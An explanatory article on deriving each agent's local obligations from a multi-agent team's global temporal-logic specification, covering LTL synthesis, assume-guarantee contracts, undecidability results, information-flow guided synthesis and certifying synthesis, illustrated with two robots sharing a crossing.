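# Deriving each agent's obligations automatically from a team's global specification

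## What it means to derive local duties from a team goal

A global specification states precisely which behaviors of a whole team are acceptable. The team's members, called agents, may be robots, programs or parts of a computer chip, and each has its own observations and actions. No single agent controls what the team does, so the global specification cannot serve directly as an instruction to any one of them. Deriving local duties means computing a requirement for each agent, called its obligation, such that the global specification holds whenever every agent meets its obligation. Most of the research is in formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes systems in logic and proves facts about them, but control theory and machine learning have also contributed.

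The practical reasons for dividing a system this way are familiar from engineering. Filippidis and Murray (2015), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, mention that smaller problems are easier to solve, that different contractors can build different parts, and that a well-described part can be reused in another system. They add that the difficulty then shifts from designing one large system to making the pieces fit together.

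### Two robots at a crossing

*Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2021) uses a small example that shows most of the difficulty of deriving local duties from a team goal. Two robots in a factory carry parts between machines, and their routes share a crossing. The robots must not crash there, and a robot that reaches the crossing must eventually get across. Each robot also has its own tasks, such as visiting certain machines.

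Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes such requirements exact. An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of steps, called a trace, in which basic statements such as "robot 1 is at the crossing" are true or false at each step. Besides the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has a few operators for time:

- ○p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.
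- ◇p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- □p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.

The operators can be nested. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) write □◇kitchen for a robot that must keep returning to the kitchen, and □(request → ◇response) for one that must eventually answer every request.

Let at₁ stand for "robot 1 has arrived at the crossing" and go₁ for "robot 1 moves ahead", with at₂ and go₂ for the other robot. Finkbeiner and Passing's two requirements are then:

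safe = □¬((at₁ ∧ ○go₁) ∧ (at₂ ∧ ○go₂))

cross₁ = □(at₁ → ○◇go₁), and likewise cross₂ for robot 2

In words, whenever both robots stand at the crossing, they do not both move ahead at the next step. Whenever a robot stands at the crossing, it moves ahead at some later step.

The first requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. If a trace violates it, the crash occurs at a specific step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The second is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. No finite wait violates it, because the robot might still move at the next step.

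Either robot can guarantee one of the two requirements without help, but not both. Robot 1 can guarantee safety by never moving, or its own crossing by always moving. To satisfy cross₁ it must enter at some step, and whichever step it picks, robot 2 might enter at the same one. Waiting for robot 2 to leave does not help, since robot 2 might stand at the crossing forever. The same argument applies to robot 2. Yet the pair can easily succeed together, for instance if one robot commits to giving way.

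### Synthesis as a game, and what it costs

The argument above treats robot 2 as an opponent who may do anything. Reactive synthesis, which computes a strategy that meets a specification for every sequence of inputs, treats the environment the same way. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes synthesis as a game between a system and its environment. Each player controls some of the basic statements and decides at every step which of them to make true, with the environment usually choosing first. The system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy, and unrealizable otherwise.

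Their example is a system that must grant a request exactly one step after it arrives, □(request ⇔ ○grant). The system can always satisfy this specification by remembering one bit, whether a request came at the previous step. If the system must instead grant exactly one step before each request, the specification becomes unrealizable. Plenty of traces satisfy the reversed formula, but the system would have to foresee the environment's next choice. Realizability is therefore stricter than logical consistency. Robot 1 faces the same problem, because safe ∧ cross₁ is consistent but robot 1 alone cannot realize it.

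For a single agent, the problem is decidable but computationally hard. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) restates the classical result that deciding realizability for full LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the running time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. At n = 6, 2ⁿ is 64, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 18 billion billion. The usual method first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads the trace and tracks what remains to be satisfied. This automaton can already be doubly exponential in size. The algorithm then solves a game on the automaton's states.

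A restricted form of specification called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, avoids that translation. It has the shape

(initial condition ∧ □ rule ∧ □◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (initial condition ∧ □ rule ∧ □◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₖ)

where the left side describes the environment and the right side the system. The rules restrict single steps, for example that a robot on a grid moves only to a neighboring cell. Each □◇ clause names a condition that must recur forever. As Ehlers and Khalimov explain, the rules define a graph of possible moves, and the algorithm looks for positions from which the system can always either get closer to its next goal or wait legitimately, because some recurring condition on the environment's side has not come true.

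The running time falls to a single exponential in the number of basic statements, and to a polynomial if that number is fixed. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) gives a running time of O(n³mk) for a graph with n states, where n grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some requirements that are not in GR(1) form can be rewritten to fit it. For example, cross₁ can be expressed by adding a variable that records an arrival not yet followed by a move, and requiring that variable to be false infinitely often. Other requirements cannot be handled this way. Ehlers and Khalimov's example is "eventually the robot stays in a stable zone forever", ◇□ inStableZone, and a single clause of this kind makes the standard GR(1) algorithm inapplicable.

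Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to practice here. Křetínský and colleagues observe that a small part of the game often determines who wins, so their tool builds the automaton piece by piece. In the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, the best dedicated tool solved 1,297 of 1,586 LTL problems, with an hour and 160 GB of memory for each. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 wrote a candidate circuit, a model checker (a program that exhaustively tests a design against a formula) checked it for violations, and GPT-5.5 repaired the circuit when the check failed. This method solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair.

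All of these figures are for one agent that faces an environment. With several agents that observe different things, the problem can become undecidable.

### Contracts and refinement

Robot 1 fails only because it must be ready for every conceivable robot 2. The natural remedy is to let it make an assumption about robot 2. An assume-guarantee contract does this with a pair C = (A, G), where the assumption A describes what the agent may rely on and the guarantee G describes what it delivers as long as A holds. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) uses a definition in which an implementation of the contract is anything that satisfies A → G, and a valid environment is anything that satisfies A. A GR(1) specification is already such a pair, with its left side as A and its right side as G.

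Filippidis and Murray trace the idea to Hoare's 1969 logic for terminating programs, where a precondition serves as the assumption and a postcondition as the guarantee. Misra and Chandy applied it to distributed systems in 1981, and Meyer promoted it for software libraries in 1992 under the name "design by contract".

One contract refines another if it can safely take the other's place. Formally, C = (A, G) refines C′ = (A′, G′) when

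(A′ → A) ∧ ((G ∨ ¬A) → (G′ ∨ ¬A′))

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. Filippidis and Murray mention a refrigerator that keeps food cold if the plug supplies uninterrupted power. A refrigerator that keeps food cold through outages of up to an hour has a weaker assumption and the same guarantee, so its contract refines the first one. A kitchen designed around the first refrigerator will therefore work with the second.

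### Two tests for a set of duties

Any proposed set of obligations has to pass two tests. First, the obligations must be sufficient, meaning that together they imply the global specification. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state this for a team of n agents with obligations φ₁, …, φₙ, where each φᵢ mentions only statements from agent i's own vocabulary. They call the tuple a contract, which can certify a global specification Φ only if every trace that satisfies all of the φᵢ also satisfies Φ.

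The second test is whether each agent can realize its own obligation. Filippidis and Murray require that, for every module, some machine implements the module's specification whatever the rest of the system does within the assumptions.

Derivation must produce duties that pass both tests, since either test is trivial to pass alone. Suppose both robots receive the duty "never enter the crossing". Both can keep it, and no crash occurs, but neither robot ever crosses, so the duties are not sufficient. Suppose instead that each robot receives the requirements that concern it, so robot 1 gets safe ∧ cross₁ and robot 2 gets safe ∧ cross₂. These duties are sufficient by construction, but neither robot can realize its own.

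The usual way to make an unrealizable duty realizable is to add assumptions. An agent with the contract (A, G) promises only A → G, so the first test must now check whether these weaker promises together imply the global specification. In *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) write the team's goal as a contract with no assumption, and call a decomposition correct if the combined contract of the parts refines it. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that the network satisfy the global specification whenever every part meets its contract.

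### When each agent waits for the other

The gap between G and A → G is easy to fall into. Let agent 1 control an action a and agent 2 an action b, and let the team's goal be that both eventually happen, ◇a ∧ ◇b. Agent 1 promises to do a eventually if agent 2 does b eventually, and agent 2 promises the reverse:

agent 1: ◇b → ◇a

agent 2: ◇a → ◇b

Each contract is realizable, since an agent can act at the first step. Each agent guarantees exactly what the other assumes, and the two guarantees together are the team's goal. But if both agents stay idle forever, both assumptions are false, which makes both implications true, so the agents satisfy their contracts without achieving the team's goal.

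Filippidis and Murray give the same example with repeated actions. Alice must do *a* some time after she sees *b*, and Bob must do *b* some time after he sees *a*. Both can meet these obligations by doing nothing. If Bob also had to do *b* once without waiting for Alice, she would have to respond with *a*, then he with *b*, and so on forever.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show that whether guarantees that depend on each other can be safely combined depends on what they guarantee. In their example, two variables c and d start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. If each process guarantees that its own variable is always 0, assuming the other's is, we can correctly conclude that both stay 0. But suppose each instead guarantees that its variable eventually equals 1, assuming the other's does. The same processes satisfy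 these guarantees, yet we cannot conclude that both variables eventually equal 1, because they stay 0 forever.

The "always" version works because if both variables go wrong, either one process changes its variable first or both change at once, so at least one process breaks its guarantee with no earlier violation by the other. This argument requires a stricter contract than A → G. Under that implication, two agents who both break an "always" promise at step 5 have each kept their contracts, since each one's assumption is false over the whole trace. An agent could also misbehave first and be excused by the other's later violation. This defect led Abadi and Lamport to the stricter form, which requires the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

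Under that reading, we can resolve the question by induction over time steps. Let agent 1 be responsible for p and agent 2 for q at every step.

1. At step 0 no assumption can have failed yet, so p and q both hold.
2. If p and q have held at every step up to t − 1, agent 1 must keep p at step t because q has held so far, and agent 2 must keep q because p has.
3. Hence p and q hold at every step.

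LTL can express the two stricter contracts as ¬(q U ¬p) and ¬(p U ¬q). The first requires p to hold at any step if q held at all earlier steps. Together they imply □p ∧ □q.

The induction fails when the promise is "eventually a", because idleness breaks that promise at no particular step. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". Induction can still work for some liveness promises. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan (1999) considers a processor in which an instruction finishes only if its operands arrive, and the operands arrive only if other instructions finish. This reliance is circular, but an instruction that produces an operand always enters the machine before the one that consumes it. McMillan can therefore prove the promise for instructions that enter at time t while assuming it only for those that entered up to t − 1. The proof took five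 model-checking runs and 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor. It depends on a delay somewhere in every cycle of reliance, so the method does not apply to the two idle agents, whose cycle has no delay.

If contracts keep the plain reading A → G, circular reliance has to go altogether. Kanno and colleagues prove that a decomposition of their kind, in which each group of agents has its own formula to satisfy plus assumptions about its neighbors, is correct if and only if two conditions hold:

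- Every assumption about a neighbor admits all the behaviors that the neighbor's own guarantee allows.
- The dependencies contain no cycle, where one group depends on another if the other is capable of violating its assumption.

The second condition is necessary because the agents around a cycle could all violate one another's assumptions at once, and every contract would then hold vacuously. Ordering the dependencies is safe, but it excludes teams whose members depend on each other. The one-step-longer reading allows those teams but places stronger requirements on each agent's controller. Kanno and colleagues know of no method that constructs such controllers for general temporal-logic specifications.

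### Deriving duties and checking them

The two tests can serve a designer who has already written the duties. Much of the available software also relies on the designer to write them. Narter and colleagues list OCRA, which takes a designer's contracts for the parts and generates the logical proofs needed to show they refine the contract of the whole, and AGREE, which verifies models of a system's architecture against the contracts of its components. An extension of OCRA adjusts parameters in contracts that the designer supplies. Synthesis research long had a similar gap. Finkbeiner and Passing note that most earlier assume-guarantee algorithms either expected the user to provide the assumptions or needed a set of coordinated strategies beforehand.

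Deriving local duties means finding duties that are not given in advance. If the team can succeed at all, it is always possible to fix a complete program for every agent and make that program its duty. Filippidis and Murray reject this as far more restrictive than necessary, because a useful duty constrains only what the other agents depend on. Their algorithm starts from each module's goals and adds the missing assumptions. Each assumption it gives to one module becomes a guarantee that another must deliver.

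Methods vary a good deal in how much they derive. Kanno and colleagues begin with a global specification that is already a conjunction of one formula per agent, so only the assumptions remain to be derived. Adalat and colleagues begin with a single shared formula and search a finite collection of candidate obligations for tuples that imply it. In Filippidis and Murray's setting, a person must still state what each module is for, because no algorithm could determine this. If those goals cannot all hold together, the algorithm reports the conflict and leaves a person to resolve it, because any resolution would change what the designer meant.

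## What each agent can observe, and when no algorithm exists

An obligation is realizable only if the agent can meet it using what it observes. The crossing example did not specify what the robots can see. If robot 1 has no sensor that detects robot 2, it cannot follow a rule such as "wait while the other robot is there". When several agents each see a different part of the situation, there may be no algorithm for determining whether the team can satisfy its specification.

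Researchers use an architecture to describe what each agent can observe. An architecture is a directed graph whose nodes are the agents and the environment, and each arrow carries variables that one node writes and another reads. An agent's strategy maps the history of the variables the agent reads to its next output. The agent therefore acts the same way in any two situations that give it the same history, even where the global specification requires different actions. The distributed synthesis problem is to decide whether each agent can have a finite-state program such that the programs together satisfy the specification, whatever the environment does.

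### The theorem of Pnueli and Rosner

In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that this problem is undecidable for LTL specifications, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. This is true even with only two agents, when the environment sends each agent its own input and neither agent sees the other's input or output.

Many such teams can still succeed. A program that tries every combination of finite-state strategies will eventually find one that works, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, so some methods limit the size of the strategies in advance.

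The proof shows that an algorithm for distributed synthesis could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) ever stops. No algorithm can solve the halting problem. Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005), give a version of the proof that builds a specification from a Turing machine M:

1. The environment can send each agent a start signal at any time. From then on, the agent must print the successive configurations of M, symbol by symbol. A configuration records the tape, the position of the reading head and the internal state.
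2. The first two configurations that an agent prints must be correct.
3. Suppose the agents begin printing two configurations at the same step, and one configuration is the successor of the other. Then the next two configurations they print must stand in the same relation.

Suppose both agents always print the first i configurations correctly. The environment may have started agent 2 slightly later, so that agent 2 prints configuration i − 1 while agent 1 prints configuration i. Agent 2 then prints configuration i, and rule 3 forces agent 1 to print the correct configuration i + 1. Agent 1 does not know when agent 2 started, so it cannot tell whether a mistake would break the rule and must print the whole computation correctly every time.

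The specification also requires both agents to keep returning to the symbol for "halted". They can do this only if M halts, so the specification is realizable exactly when M halts.

Letting the agents read each other's output does not help. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's construction, the environment gives each agent a private key, and the rules apply to the decrypted output, so each agent can read what the other prints without understanding it.

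Simplifying the specification makes the problem decidable only in some cases. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) proves that the problem stays undecidable for formulas with a single "eventually" applied to statements about the current and next step. It is decidable for formulas with a single "always" and no nested "next" if the agents receive entirely separate inputs. The crossing's safety rule has this form, but cross₁ does not. If a third agent receives the inputs of both the others, the problem can be undecidable even for these formulas. For specifications without "next" that consist of safety assumptions and simple guarantees, the paper gives an algorithm for every architecture.

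### Pipelines and information forks

Pnueli and Rosner also found that the problem is decidable for some architectures, including pipelines, where the environment sends input only to the first agent and each agent sends messages only to the next. The second agent learns only from the first, so the first can work out what the second will read and do. The same is true of each later agent and the one after it. An algorithm can therefore remove the agents one at a time, starting with the best informed, until a single-agent problem remains.

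Each removal can make the automaton exponentially larger. For n agents, Finkbeiner and Schewe give a running time that is a tower of n exponentials. With three agents and an input of size 3, that is roughly 2 to the power 2⁸, a number with 78 digits.

Their paper also settles which architectures are decidable. The obstacle is an information fork, in which the environment can pass information to each of two agents that the other cannot deduce. More exactly, agents p and q, whose programs are not yet fixed, form a fork if there are a set P of other nodes, including the environment, and a set V of variables that neither p nor q reads, such that:

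- the variables in V can carry information from the environment to every node in P;
- some node in P sends p a variable that q does not read;
- some node in P sends q a variable that p does not read.

Distributed synthesis is decidable if and only if the architecture contains no information fork. Checking for forks takes time proportional to n²v for n nodes and v variables.

Two robots with private sensors form a fork. If robot 2 also receives all of robot 1's sensor readings, the fork disappears, because robot 2 then knows at least as much as robot 1. There is also no fork when all agents see everything. Holding the program of one of the two agents fixed also removes a fork. Finkbeiner and Schewe expect this to be common in maintenance, where engineers change a few components and leave the rest unchanged.

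A team with an information fork still has good obligations if it can succeed at all, because each agent's complete program can serve as its obligation. In *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe give algorithms that check proposed obligations for sufficiency and realizability on every architecture. No algorithm can always find the obligations or establish that none exist, so their method leaves that step to a person.

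### Agents that do not move in step

So far, all agents have moved in lockstep, and each has noticed every change in its inputs. In an asynchronous system, a scheduler decides which agents move at each step. An agent may miss a value because the sender changed it too soon, or it may read the same value twice.

Schewe and Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Asynchronous Systems*, prove that the problem is then decidable only if at most one agent's program is unknown. Even pipelines become undecidable. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. Given pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (bb, b), the task is to find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined in order, spell the same text as their second words. Here the first pair followed by the second gives "abb" both ways.

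In the proof, one agent prints a sequence of pair numbers and the other prints a text. Neither receives any useful input, so each prints the same thing under every schedule. One schedule lines up the pair numbers with the first words of the pairs, and another with the second words. A specification that checks both schedules is realizable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

### Unreliable links and repeated consensus

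Undecidability arises when agents know different things, so letting them share everything they know can help in some settings. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found algorithms for some asynchronous architectures, such as trees, in which agents exchange their complete histories whenever they synchronize. Even with this sharing, the problem remains undecidable in general.

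Bollig and colleagues prove that LTL synthesis is undecidable for two agents who communicate in rounds over unreliable links. In each round, both agents receive inputs and send each other a message, and at least one of the messages arrives. A message may contain everything its sender has seen, but the sender does not learn whether it arrived. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

The result depends on the missing acknowledgment. In an earlier paper, Bérard, Bollig and colleagues assumed that both agents immediately learn which messages arrived. Under that assumption, synthesis is decidable if and only if there is a fixed limit on how many rounds in a row can pass without a delivery. The new model meets this condition because every round has a delivery.

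The first round has three possible outcomes: only agent 2 receives a message, both agents do, or only agent 1 does. Agent 2 cannot tell the first outcome from the second, because it receives a message in both and does not know whether its own arrived. Agent 1 likewise cannot tell the second from the third. The outcomes therefore form a line in which any two neighbors look the same to one of the agents. Each further round splits every history into three, so after r rounds the line contains 3ʳ histories.

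Bollig and colleagues use this line as the memory of a counter machine, a simple computer whose halting problem is also undecidable. The agents' outputs mark some of the histories, and a counter value of c means that one in 3ᶜ is marked. After three rounds there are 27 histories, so all 27 are marked if the counter is at 0, nine if it is at 1, and three if it is at 2. To add one to the counter, the agents keep the number of marks the same while the number of histories triples. LTL can check only one history at a time, but neighboring histories share one agent's view and therefore that agent's output, so these checks together constrain the whole line. The resulting specification is realizable if and only if the machine never halts.

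The paper also determines when synthesis is decidable if the links are more reliable. It describes a restriction on the links by the set of infinite delivery sequences that may occur, and covers every such set that a finite automaton can recognize. The result uses consensus, a standard problem in distributed computing in which each agent proposes a value and both must irrevocably decide on the same one of the proposals. Bollig and colleagues prove that synthesis is decidable exactly when, after any possible history of deliveries, the agents could start consensus again with new proposals and be sure to agree within some fixed number of rounds.

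If agent 1's messages always arrive, for instance, both agents can adopt agent 1's proposal after one round, so synthesis is decidable. If instead any messages can be lost until some unknown point, after which every message arrives, the agents can eventually reach consensus. But no fixed number of rounds is always enough, so synthesis remains undecidable.

In the decidable cases, the line of histories breaks into pieces of limited size, so it cannot encode an unbounded counter. Bounded consensus also restores something like the order in a pipeline. Within a fixed number of rounds, the two agents can agree on one agent whose message has got through, though it need not always be the same one. Bollig and colleagues use this in a procedure that constructs the agents' programs whenever suitable ones exist. Their results cover only two agents.

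### Duties to inform

If an agent fails because it lacks information, the natural obligation to derive is that someone else must inform it. Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses (2022), in *Information Flow Guided Synthesis (Full Version)*, do this automatically for two agents. In their example, agent A sees a bit called in and can write to a channel c. Agent B sees only c, and must eventually set its output to true if in was true at the start, and never otherwise:

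φ_B = in ↔ ◇out

B only needs A's signals to reveal the bit eventually, but this is hard to state as a rule about A's behavior. A could copy the bit to c, send its negation, or encode it in the length of a delay. An assumption that fixes one of these protocols would exclude good programs for A that use another.

No single trace can show whether they do. Suppose in is true and A sends 1 at every step. This informs B if A would have sent something else had in been false, and tells B nothing if A always sends 1. The requirement must therefore compare traces:

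∀π, π′: (in_π ≠ in_π′) → ◇(c_π ≠ c_π′)

In words, whenever two traces π and π′ of the team start with different values of `in`, their signals on `c` must differ at some step. This is a hyperproperty, a requirement on sets of traces, and it is written in HyperLTL, which extends LTL to refer to several traces at once.

The algorithm derives such requirements from B's own specification. It looks for pairs of environment behaviors to which B must respond differently:

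Δ_B = all pairs (e, e′) such that no single output sequence of B satisfies φ_B with both e and e′

The information-flow assumption is that whenever two traces of the team contain such a pair, B's inputs differ somewhere between them. Every correct team satisfies this assumption, because if B received identical inputs in both traces, it would produce identical outputs, which by the definition of Δ_B would violate φ_B in at least one of the traces. The assumption therefore excludes no solutions, whereas an assumption about A's behavior would usually exclude some.

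But it can be too weak to build B. Suppose A sends 1 forever if in is true, and otherwise switches to 0 after n steps. The signals eventually differ, but if B does not know n, it can never conclude that in was true. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore add a time bound, which A's program determines later. This stronger version can exclude valid teams, for instance when the time at which A can send the information depends on an event that only A observes. They give a condition under which it excludes none, but checking it takes quadruply exponential time.

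The construction then proceeds in three stages:

1. The algorithm builds a prototype of each agent, called a hyper implementation, which has direct access to the information that it will later receive in coded form. An extra signal tells the prototype when the information has arrived, and it may not act on the information before then.
2. Each prototype must also send whatever the other agent needs. This is its duty to inform.
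3. The algorithm combines the prototypes. Now that it knows how A encodes the information, it replaces B's direct access with a decoder that reads the actual signals.

B's prototype works with every A that fulfills its duty to inform, so the algorithm can build it without knowing A's program.

### A bit that must arrive in time

The 2022 method cannot handle deadlines, since information that arrives "eventually" may arrive too late, and it works only if a finite amount of information is enough for the whole run. *Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses, 2024) removes both restrictions for safety specifications. Its method compares finite input histories of equal length. Two histories conflict at step m if m is the first step by which no single output sequence of B can be correct for both. B's inputs must then differ before step m.

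Suppose A sees a new bit at every step and B must output it two steps later:

φ_B = □(in ↔ ○○out)

Agents A and B share a one-bit channel c. What an agent writes at each step can depend only on what it read at earlier steps.

1. Take two input histories that first differ at step k. B's outputs must differ at step k + 2.
2. B can base its output at step k + 2 only on signals up to step k + 1, so the signals must differ by then.
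3. A's inputs before step k are the same in both histories, so its signals up to step k are the same too. The signals must therefore differ at exactly step k + 1.

A's duty is thus that whenever two histories first differ at some step, its signals must differ at the next one. This covers every bit in the stream, because for each bit there are two histories that first differ there. The duty leaves the code open. The table shows two codes that A could use:

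| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sees | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends (copying) | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends (negating) | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B outputs | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A could even switch between the two codes, as long as the switch depends only on earlier bits, which B already knows. If A waits one step longer before sending, B misses its deadline.

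To build B, the algorithm groups input histories into information classes, so that one output is correct for every history in a class. Two classes are enough here, one for each value of the bit that B must output next, even though the stream never ends and the number of possible histories keeps growing. B's prototype reads the current class and outputs its bit.

For A, the authors' tool FlowSy uses a simple rule that is stronger than necessary. A must either copy the bit at every step or negate it at every step:

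□(in ↔ ○c) ∨ □(in ↔ ○¬c)

This is an ordinary LTL formula about single traces, so FlowSy can use standard synthesis methods, which are much faster than synthesis from hyperproperties. Once it has chosen A's code, it replaces the class in B's prototype with the signal on c.

### Measured results and limits

In the 2022 experiments, the researchers wrote the information-flow assumptions by hand and then measured synthesis times. One task was an atomic commit, in which an agent may output "true" only if its own inputs and the other agent's are all true. With five inputs per agent and information flowing one way, the new method built both agents in 1.6 seconds. One existing method needed 9.3 seconds, and another did not finish within 30 minutes. When information had to flow both ways, the new method took 79 seconds with three inputs and ran out of time with four, while the existing methods already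 failed with two.

FlowSy derives the assumptions itself. The 2024 paper compares it with BoSyHyper, a tool that synthesizes programs directly from hyperproperties, with a limit of 600 seconds:

| Task | Information classes | FlowSy | BoSyHyper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, 1 step later | 2 | 1.7 s | 1.0 s |
| One bit, 2 steps later | 2 | 1.9 s | timeout |
| One bit, 5 steps later | 2 | 2.4 s | timeout |
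| Two independent bits, 1 step later | 4 | 5.3 s | timeout |
| Three independent bits, 1 step later | 8 | 36.8 s | timeout |
| "And" of three bits, 1 step later | 8 | 9.2 s | timeout |
| "And" of four bits, 1 step later | 16 | timeout | timeout |

The second row is the worked example. Longer delays add little computation because the number of classes stays at two. Adding bits takes much more computation because each one doubles the number of classes. These systems are very small, and FlowSy also fails on four independent bits.

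The procedure that finds the classes may never terminate, and FlowSy's rule for the sender needs at least as many channel variables as there are bits to send. Both papers treat only two agents. With more, it may be unclear which one has the duty to inform, since several might each hold part of the information.

The method also needs a global specification that is already a conjunction of one formula per agent, each relating only that agent's outputs to the environment. The crossing's safety rule does not have this form because it restricts both robots' moves together. Even if each robot always knows where the other is, one of them still has to give way, and a duty to inform does not determine which one.

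## Synthesizing a commitment together with each agent's strategy

The specification does not determine which robot should give way. In *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)*, Finkbeiner and Passing (2021) use an algorithm to make that choice. Their method, certifying synthesis, computes a strategy for each agent, which determines everything the agent does, and a certificate, which describes the behavior that the other agents may rely on.

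### What each agent must satisfy

The method starts from an architecture with n agents and a global specification φ, written as a conjunction of smaller formulas. It has three parts:

1. Split φ among the agents. Agent i's part, φᵢ, contains every conjunct that mentions an output of agent i, and every conjunct that mentions no agent's output at all. A conjunct that mentions the outputs of several agents goes to all of them.
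2. Search for a strategy sᵢ and a certificate ψᵢ for each agent. In the basic version, each certificate is an LTL formula.
3. Accept the result only if every agent i meets the condition

sᵢ ⊨ ψᵢ ∧ (Ψᵢ → φᵢ)

The symbol ⊨ means that every trace on which agent i follows sᵢ satisfies the formula, whatever the environment and the other agents do. Ψᵢ is the conjunction of the other agents' certificates, so with three agents Ψ₁ is ψ₂ ∧ ψ₃.

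At the crossing, φ₁ is safe ∧ cross₁ and φ₂ is safe ∧ cross₂. Neither robot could realize its part alone. With certificates, each robot has to satisfy its part only if the other keeps its certificate, but it must always keep its own.

In contract terms, Ψᵢ is agent i's assumption, and it contains only what the other agents guarantee.

### Why the promises add up

The proof that such strategies satisfy φ takes four steps. Let σ be any trace that the team produces when every agent follows its strategy.

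1. Every strategy satisfies its own certificate on all traces, so σ satisfies ψ₁, …, ψₙ.
2. Therefore σ satisfies every Ψᵢ.
3. Every strategy also satisfies Ψᵢ → φᵢ, so σ satisfies every φᵢ.
4. Every conjunct of φ belongs to at least one φᵢ, so σ satisfies φ.

The argument needs no induction over time steps, so it covers liveness as well as safety. It works because ψᵢ is outside the implication. The agents may rely on each other in a circle, but each must satisfy its own certificate even if others violate theirs.

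Suppose the two idle agents use their promises, ◇b → ◇a and ◇a → ◇b, as certificates, with φ₁ = ◇a and φ₂ = ◇b. If neither agent ever acts, agent 2's certificate is true, so agent 1 still has to satisfy ◇a. A strategy that waits for b before doing a fails this condition, so certifying synthesis rejects it.

Conversely, if some strategies together satisfy φ, suitable certificates exist for them. Let each ψᵢ describe exactly what sᵢ does. Each agent then keeps its certificate automatically. If all the other agents keep theirs too, the trace is one that the team produces, so it satisfies φ and hence φᵢ. Finkbeiner and Passing write these descriptions in LTL, but some strategies have no exact LTL description. An example is the strategy of an agent that repeats its input one step later, but only at even steps, because LTL cannot express whether a step is even unless a variable shows it. The transition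 systems in their implementation can describe such an agent.

The method does not rule out any team that could succeed, but the search may run forever if no solution exists. In the worst case, a certificate is the agent's complete program, so the method is useful mainly when much smaller certificates are enough.

### Two solutions for the crossing

Suppose robot 2 commits to yielding whenever both robots are waiting:

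ψ₂ = □((at₁ ∧ at₂) → ○¬go₂)

Robot 1 can now move at the step after every arrival. This satisfies cross₁. It also satisfies safe, because robot 2 stays where it is whenever both robots have arrived.

Robot 2 needs a commitment in return, for example that robot 1 never blocks the crossing:

ψ₁ = □(at₁ → ○go₁)

Suppose robot 2 moves whenever robot 1 was not at the crossing in the previous step. No crash can occur, but cross₂ may still fail. The environment controls at₁ and can make it true at every step, as if robot 1 returned immediately after each crossing. Robot 1 then satisfies its certificate by moving each time, while robot 2 waits forever.

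Finkbeiner and Passing point out that the priority rule works if robot 1 is never back at the crossing immediately after leaving it. That is an assumption about the factory, and somebody would have to check it. They add that slightly more complicated certificates make it unnecessary, and they describe certificates with two states in which the robots take turns. One way to write such a pair in LTL is:

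ψ₁ = go₁ ∧ □(go₁ ↔ ○¬go₁)

ψ₂ = ¬go₂ ∧ □(go₂ ↔ ○¬go₂)

Robot 1 moves at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and robot 2 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. They never move at the same step, which gives safe. Each moves again within two steps of any arrival, which gives cross₁ and cross₂. If both robots are at the crossing at every step, the two solutions behave as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
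| Who moves under priority | robot 1 | robot 1 | robot 1 | robot 1 | robot 1 | robot 1 |
| Who moves when taking turns | robot 2 | robot 1 | robot 2 | robot 1 | robot 2 | robot 1 |

When robots take turns, one may have to wait at an empty crossing, and with these particular formulas it also pauses at every second step elsewhere in the factory. The specification φ allows these delays and doesn't determine which robot gets the even steps. If the designers care about either, they have to add requirements to φ.

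### Certificates as small machines

An LTL certificate is easy to write but takes a lot of computation to check. To verify that a strategy satisfies it, an algorithm may first have to make the formula's automaton deterministic, which can enlarge the automaton exponentially. The implementation therefore represents each certificate as a deterministic transition system, a finite-state machine in which each state fixes the agent's outputs and each input leads to exactly one next state. The certificate leaves out any output that no other agent reads.

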